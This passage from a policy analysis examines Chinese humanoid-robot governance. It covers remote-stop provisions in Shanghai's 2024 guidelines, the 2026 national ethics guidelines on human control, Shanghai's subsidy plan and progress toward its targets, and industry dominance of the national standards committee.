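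China's framework for humanoid standards, which the industry ministry's technical committee released in February 2026, is broader. Robotics and Automation News, a trade publication, reports that it includes a "minimum risk condition", under which a robot that loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation must default to a safe state, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms. A two-legged robot cannot freeze by locking its joints mid-step, since that could tip it over. The trade report presents the condition as a requirement, but the framework mainly sets out which standards the industry needs. The mandatory standard on mechanical safety is still being planned, so engineers do not yet have a binding test of what counts as a safe state.

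### Whether developers should have a remote stop

A remote stop is useful when the user cannot or will not stop the robot. The user may be asleep, out of the house or trapped under the machine, or may have sent the robot to hurt somebody. A developer might also discover that an update makes every robot in a fleet misjudge stairs, and a single remote command would stop them much faster than phoning thousands of users.

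The most serious objection is that attackers could use the same channel. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let an outsider take control of several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoids. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with cybersecurity receiving less attention.

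Developers can limit the danger by designing the channel to carry only a command to stop safely, and by having the robot check that the command is genuine. An attacker who got through could then halt the robots but not steer them. Halting them could still cause problems, for example if all of a hospital's robots sat down in the corridors at once.

A company could also stop a robot because its owner missed a subscription payment, or an official could use the stop to disable a particular person's robot. The Chinese wording of Article 22 would not justify either act, since the owner is in control and the robot is doing nothing wrong. But the company decides in private whether the article's conditions are met. It would be fairer to require the company to tell the owner at once, record its reason and accept an independent review.

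A remote stop also fails when the robot has no connection, such as in an elevator or a cellar, or after the developer goes bankrupt and shuts down its servers. The usual solution is for the robot to enter a safe state on its own when it loses the signal. But a network failure could then stop thousands of robots at once, including one halfway through lifting a patient out of bed. That robot should finish the lift or lower the patient before it stops, so the safe state has to depend on the task.

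A remote stop is useful against malicious users and fleet-wide faults, provided that it is narrow in scope and secure. For most other emergencies, a button within reach and an automatic response on the robot would be faster and not depend on a network. Article 22 requires only the developer's interrupt, which should have been a backup to these local controls.

### What the 2026 national ethics guidelines add

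The 2026 national ethics guidelines cover human control in much more detail than the 2024 text. According to Xinhua, they state that robots should always remain under effective human supervision and authorisation, and that people must be able to suspend them. Developers should build in a way for a person to intervene, take over control, and pause, adjust or end the robot's operation when necessary.

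Pausing and adjusting are useful additions to interrupting, because a robot does not always need to be shut off. A nurse who sees one walking too fast past a frail patient may only want it to slow down. Taking over control is more complicated. Nobody can work a humanoid's ankles by hand quickly enough to keep it upright, so the person would have to decide where it goes and what it does while the software keeps it balanced. Taking over will not help if the balance software has failed.

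The national guidelines also call for a dedicated system of human supervision for highly autonomous robots that keep learning and adapting. Developers should define which decisions the robot may make alone and when a person must confirm. This is better than Article 19 because it replaces the vague word "method" with a list of decisions. The hotel could let its robot choose a path around the trolley but require confirmation before it enters a guest's room.

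If staff have to approve every small movement, they will soon approve everything without looking. It would make sense to require confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo, and to require it before they begin. A care robot should ask before it lifts a patient, so that it doesn't have to stop partway and wait for an answer. People's Daily reports that the national guidelines call for risk assessment and design graded by potential harm, which would support stricter controls on lifting a patient than on delivering towels.

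In Liu Yin's report, Li Tao describes supervision as a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene. This description connects the concerns of Articles 7 and 22, which the 2024 text leaves separate. A night nurse who has a stop button but doesn't know what the robot is doing would not meet it, nor would an engineer who understands the robot but cannot reach it.

The national guidelines still do not fill several gaps in Article 22. The published accounts give no response time, no test for the stop function and no rule on whether the user, the operator or the developer should control it. They also do not cover how a two-legged robot should pause without falling.

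Under their most original clause on control, Liu Yin reports, developers should repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update, an expansion of functions, an increase in autonomy or a change in where the robot works. If necessary, they should also put the project through ethics review again and keep records. The 2024 guidelines call for regular safety checks during use but do not require a new assessment after a software update, which can change a robot's behaviour far more than a year of wear. Deciding what counts as major will be difficult. A developer could split a large change into many small updates, and a robot that learns on the job may change considerably without any update.

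## Shanghai's humanoid robot strategy and what followed the guidelines

The guidelines' chapter on innovation, Articles 10 to 16, is about building up the humanoid industry. Article 10 urges governments, companies, universities and research institutes in every country to invest in humanoids and demonstration projects. Articles 11 and 12 call for open industrial cooperation and more research, Article 13 for a unified system of technical standards, and Article 14 for stronger protection of intellectual property. Article 15 covers the training of specialists. It also mentions "value alignment" on ethics, law and safety, but as a way to support the industry's development. Article 16 proposes a global partnership programme for the industry and, in the Chinese text, a separate campaign to promote model users of humanoids.

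Under the national guidance paper of 2023, officials already had to plan for development and safety together. The paper set a 2025 deadline for both volume production and finding effective ways to govern humanoids.

The two aims often support each other. A standard test of how a robot falls would protect patients and make hospitals more confident about buying one. The aims conflict when a safeguard adds cost or delays a launch, and the guidelines do not state which aim should come first.

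### The innovation centre after 2024

The innovation centre, the only robot builder among the signatories, presented its humanoid Qinglong on 4 July 2024, two days before the guidelines came out. China Electronics News reported that Qinglong had 43 active degrees of freedom, meaning its motors could move its body in 43 independent ways. Its strongest joint could briefly produce 400 newton-metres of torque, roughly enough to hold up a 40 kg weight one metre from the joint.

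The centre launched OpenLoong on the same day, an open-source community that shares hardware and software designs for a full-sized humanoid so that start-ups do not have to begin from nothing. OpenLoong fits Article 11's call for open cooperation, but the guidelines are very unlikely to have prompted it because it launched before they came out. Open designs also complicate Article 22, since a company that builds a robot from them could remove a stop program that the original developer wrote.

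The centre and other organisations released two grading standards in late 2024. One sorts humanoid robots into four levels, L1 to L4, by intelligence, movement and ability to work. The other sorts embodied intelligence into five levels, G1 to G5. Xing Boyang, the centre's head of research and development, explained in Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* (2025) that one difficulty was deciding what counts as a humanoid and what is only "pan-humanoid". The guidelines had left that question open. As Xing described them, the grades measure what a robot can do, so a buyer could not tell from an L4 rating whether the robot was safe around children.

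Another signatory, the Shanghai AI Industry Association (2025), approved work on ten humanoid standards in November 2024. One covers the labelling of training data, and another covers the average time a robot runs between failures. The latter is relevant to safety but does not measure how badly a failure could hurt someone.

The centre then turned to data. At WAIC in July 2025, it signed agreements with technology companies and laboratories to develop training grounds, where robots practise tasks and record the results. Its chief scientist, Jiang Lei, told China Daily that humanoids had largely mastered walking, running and jumping, and that the task for the next decade was getting them to work. The centre also helped start an international standard for humanoid data sets. According to the Pudong New Area government's *China leads in establishing first global standard for humanoid robot data*,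 the standard's working group has 58 experts from 12 countries and regions.

At WAIC in July 2026, the centre and Huawei opened a demonstration centre for training embodied AI. China Daily (2026) also reported on a new platform in Pudong, Shanghai's main robotics district, that can produce 2,000 trial robots a year. *上海人工智能制造业增长21.8%，在WAIC现场找到原因* (金, 2026) reports that the centre's Linglong robots had by then gathered data and done trial work at the car-parts maker Yanfeng.

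Nearly all of this falls under Articles 10 to 13. In June 2026 the centre announced a demonstration zone for managing robots from parts manufacture to routine maintenance, which is the closest match to the risk chapters. Article 25 also calls for life-cycle management, but for safety and recycling. TMTPost reported that Jiang hoped, at the launch, to compress 10 to 20 years of development into five to eight.

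A platform launched in Beijing the same month is closer to Article 25. It extends to market approval, decommissioning and recycling, and can give each robot a unique identity, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026).

### The 2025 Shanghai plan

A year after the guidelines, the Shanghai Municipal Government set out its strategy for the industry in the *Implementation Plan of Shanghai Municipality for the Development of the Embodied Intelligence* (2025), which runs from 28 July 2025 to 27 July 2028. By 2027, the city wants at least 20 technical breakthroughs, 100 leading firms, 100 applications, 100 internationally leading products and industry output of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion).

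The plan offers companies a lot of money:

| Purpose | Share the city may pay | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Research on key technologies | 30% of investment | 50 million yuan per project |
| Shared platforms, such as test sites | 50% of investment | 20 million yuan |
| Demonstration projects | 20% of investment | 10 million yuan |
| Sale or lease of robots | 5% of contract value | 5 million yuan |
| Computing vouchers | Not stated | 40 million yuan a year |
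| Leading work on a standard | Not stated | 1 million yuan |

Suppose a company spends 100 million yuan developing a companion robot and 20 million testing it in public rental housing, then wins a sales contract worth 50 million. If the city let the company combine the subsidies and paid the full rates, it would receive 30 million yuan for development, 4 million for testing and 2.5 million for the contract, or 36.5 million in all.

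Item 22 of the plan covers safety and ethics. The city is to set up a framework for assessing risks, keep robots' interactions with people within safety limits and in line with human values, and encourage public participation. Unlike many articles of the guidelines, the item makes clear who has to act. It specifies no funding amount or deadline. The items on training and international cooperation specify no funding amount either, so the lack of one here does not by itself prove that the city cared little about safety.

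The company could include a study of emotional dependence in its research project, and the city might pay 30% of the cost. But the company could get the same 30% for developing a better motor, which would probably help sales more, so the subsidies give it no particular reason to choose the study.

The plan does not mention the guidelines. Companies had no outside incentive to follow them, and the city could have created one by reserving its subsidies for signatories or for companies whose robots have a tested stop function.

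Item 15 of the plan supports robots for cleaning, help with meals, safety monitoring and "emotional companionship" at home. 浦东观察, a Pudong news account, reported in August 2026 that the industry likes companion robots because they serve consumers' emotional needs directly and people are clearly willing to pay for them. It also said that eight government departments, including the Ministry of Commerce, had called in June for faster trials of companion robots for groups such as older people and children. Five months later, the 2026 national ethics guidelines singled out the same two groups for extra protection against over-reliance.

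The policies do not contradict each other in principle, since a lonely pensioner may well benefit from a companion robot. But companies had subsidies for selling these robots more than a year before they had national advice on how attached users should become.

### Progress towards the targets

By late 2026, the industry was growing fast, but it was hard to tell whether the city would meet its targets.

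| Target for 2027 | Evidence by late 2026 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 breakthroughs | No public count | No test of what counts as a breakthrough |
| 100 leading firms | Over 100 embodied-AI firms in Pudong alone | Unclear how many are "leading" |
| 100 applications | Many trials, no public count | Unclear whether a short trial counts |
| 100 internationally leading products | 25 humanoid products from Pudong | Other districts and other kinds of robot also count |
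| Over 50 billion yuan of output | No separate figure | Unclear which companies belong to the industry |

The Pudong figures come from the Pudong New Area government's *Pudong accelerates scaled deployment of humanoid robot industry* (2026), which also reports sales of more than 6,000 humanoids in 2025. When the city announced the plan in August 2025, Jiefang Daily's *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (2025) reported just over 70 companies in Zhangjiang, the part of Pudong where most of them are based. The target for firms is therefore probably the closest to being met, at least if the city defines "leading" broadly.

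The output target of 50 billion yuan is the hardest to judge. Jin reports that Shanghai's larger AI companies had revenue or output of more than 637 billion yuan in 2025, but gives no separate figure for embodied intelligence. Tongji University put Pudong's humanoid industry at more than 20 billion yuan in January 2025, while a forecast quoted by Li put China's humanoid market at only 2.76 billion yuan in 2024. Pudong's figure must therefore include much more than finished robots, probably chips, software and parts. The city could come much closer to its target by counting more suppliers.

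Production figures are more reliable. Agibot, the city's largest humanoid maker, had six prototypes in 2023. By June 2026 it had made 15,000 robots, according to Xinhua's *Across China* (2026). The company hopes for revenue of 10 billion yuan in 2027, according to 查 (2026) in *黄浦江畔 具身智能产业链加速成型 2030年或率先迎来智能涌现 智能“王牌”助力上海关键跨越*. That would be a fifth of the city's target if all of it counted toward it.

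The robots' usefulness is less certain. *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found that most humanoids worked in small trials and did limited tasks. It quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading maker, saying that humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people. The technology is improving quickly, though. Zha describes two robots loading and unloading tablet computers on a production line in Nanchang, where they cut the time for one step from over 100 seconds to about 20 in four months.

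The city has meanwhile set larger targets. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Issues New Smart Manufacturing Action Plan Targeting 8,000 Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports a target of 8,000 humanoids in the city's factories by 2028, and Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports one of 100,000 by 2030. To meet both, factories would need more than twelve times as many humanoids in 2030 as in 2028.

Shanghai's industrial plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for more than 50 mass-produced models of embodied-intelligence machines and more than 500,000 units in total. It calls for AI applications to be compliant, transparent and trustworthy, but gives no numerical target or test for these qualities. On 30 November 2026, the head of the city's economy commission visited three companies in the sector and described this as a critical period for the industry, according to 上观新闻's *聚焦具身智能研发创新和场景应用 市经济信息化委加强AI产业链企业调研服务* (2026).

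### The promises in the guidelines

The guidelines also promised work that the public could check: the partnership programme (Article 16), a regular *Global Humanoid Robot Safety Assessment Report* (Article 26), and a global think tank and a database of cases (Article 28). The Law Society also expected more signatories and further revisions.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a new signatory, revised text, safety report, think tank, case database or partnership programme.

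This absence of evidence matters more for some promises than for others. New signatories join by e-mail, and the Law Society may not have announced them. A court research base could keep a database of cases for its own use. But the safety report was meant to inform the public and explain how people could give feedback and take part in oversight, so it has failed even if it was written, because the public cannot find it. The same is true of the regular public updates that the Law Society's vice-president promised in 2024.

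This may be partly because none of the three articles names a responsible body, a deadline or a source of money. The safety report would also need accident records, which robot makers hold and have little reason to share. A company that reported 30 falls could look worse than a competitor that reported none, even if the competitor's robots fell more often.

The report would be more useful now than in 2024. China made 12,800 humanoids in all of 2025, according to MERICS, and shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, according to 浦东观察. Even a short report listing robots in use, hours worked, injuries and remote stops would help a hospital decide whether to buy a humanoid.

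Companies that want to make a public commitment can also choose newer texts. The organisers of a developers' conference in Beijing released a pledge on responsible innovation in humanoid robots at the event in November 2026 (栗, 2026, *2026人形机器人开发者大会在京举办*). If each city issues its own pledge, customers will find it hard to judge the value of any of them.

### Rule-making moves to standards bodies

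Two articles on global governance describe how the drafters expected rules to develop. Article 23 calls for cooperation between countries and among scientists, industry and lawyers. Article 24 encourages interested parties to start with rules, standards and laws that apply within a limited area, then build wider agreement.

Much of the later work has been on national technical standards. In December 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up a committee on standards for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence. The committee released its framework in February 2026. TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) gives the framework's full name as the Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System. It has six areas. One of them is safety and ethics, according to the World Internet Conference, an international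 organisation based in Beijing.

In August 2026, the ministry published a draft with a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies promoting and using them. Xinhua reported that these would include standards on ethics and on assessing a robot's effects on society. If a standard on social effects required makers to publish their findings, it could serve part of the purpose of the safety report in Article 26.

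A WAIC forum on AI standards also began drafting the *Global Guidelines on Industrial Embodied Intelligence* on 17 July 2026. The guidelines will cover topics such as perception, decision-making, cooperation between machines, safety and ethics, according to China Daily's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). At the forum, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called for standards that uphold human dignity and safety. Because the guidelines are for industry, they will probably do little for families with robots at home.

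There is no evidence that the 2024 guidelines caused any of this. Eight months before they appeared, the national guidance paper had called for ways to govern humanoids, so the ministry had its own reasons to act. The clearest link is Jiang Lei, the innovation centre's chief scientist, who is also a deputy chairman of the ministry's committee. But he could have earned that place through the centre's technical work alone.

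### Whether robot makers should write the rules

The committee's other deputy chairmen include Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of Agibot, two of the country's best-known humanoid makers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* shows that four of the five deputy chairmen and about 40 of the 76 members work for companies. Most of the others come from universities and research institutes. Baidu and JD, which took part in the 2024 forum but did not sign the guidelines, each have a seat. The innovation centre is the only one of the guidelines' five signatories on the list, which includes no law society, court, consumer group, hospital or ethics committee.

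Makers know things about their robots that nobody else does, such as which joint overheats after six hours and which floor causes camera errors. If a lawyer proposed that every robot cut its power within half a second, an engineer would point out that the robot could then fall on the patient. Jiang told GMT8 Press (2026) that the industry needed governance and cooperation as well as innovation. Makers have an interest in rules because one bad accident could frighten customers away from every maker.

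But makers also profit from rules that are easy to meet. If most members' robots take three seconds to kneel after a stop command, the committee might set the limit at three seconds, although a nurse with frail patients would want one second. Competition helps a little, because a company whose robot kneels in one second would gain from a strict limit. It does not help when all the makers have the same interest, such as making companion robots that users find hard to give up.

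The ministry's chairman of the committee is not neutral either. In June 2026, the ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies began a programme to build the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 units, and a strict standard could slow it down.

It would make sense to separate testing from deciding how much risk is acceptable. Makers know how the machines work, so they could supply data on failures and design the tests. Nurses, care-home residents, insurers and others who have to live with the results could have an equal vote on the acceptable level of risk. Public consultation is a weak substitute for that vote. The ministry's August draft, a plan for 100 technical standards, was open for comment for 30 days, and few families with a care robot would have read it.

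Shanghai's 2025 plan worsens the imbalance by offering up to 1 million yuan to companies that lead work on a standard, but nothing comparable to a patients' group that wants to take part. The city could offer such groups the same support, which would cost little compared with the 50 million yuan available for a single research project.
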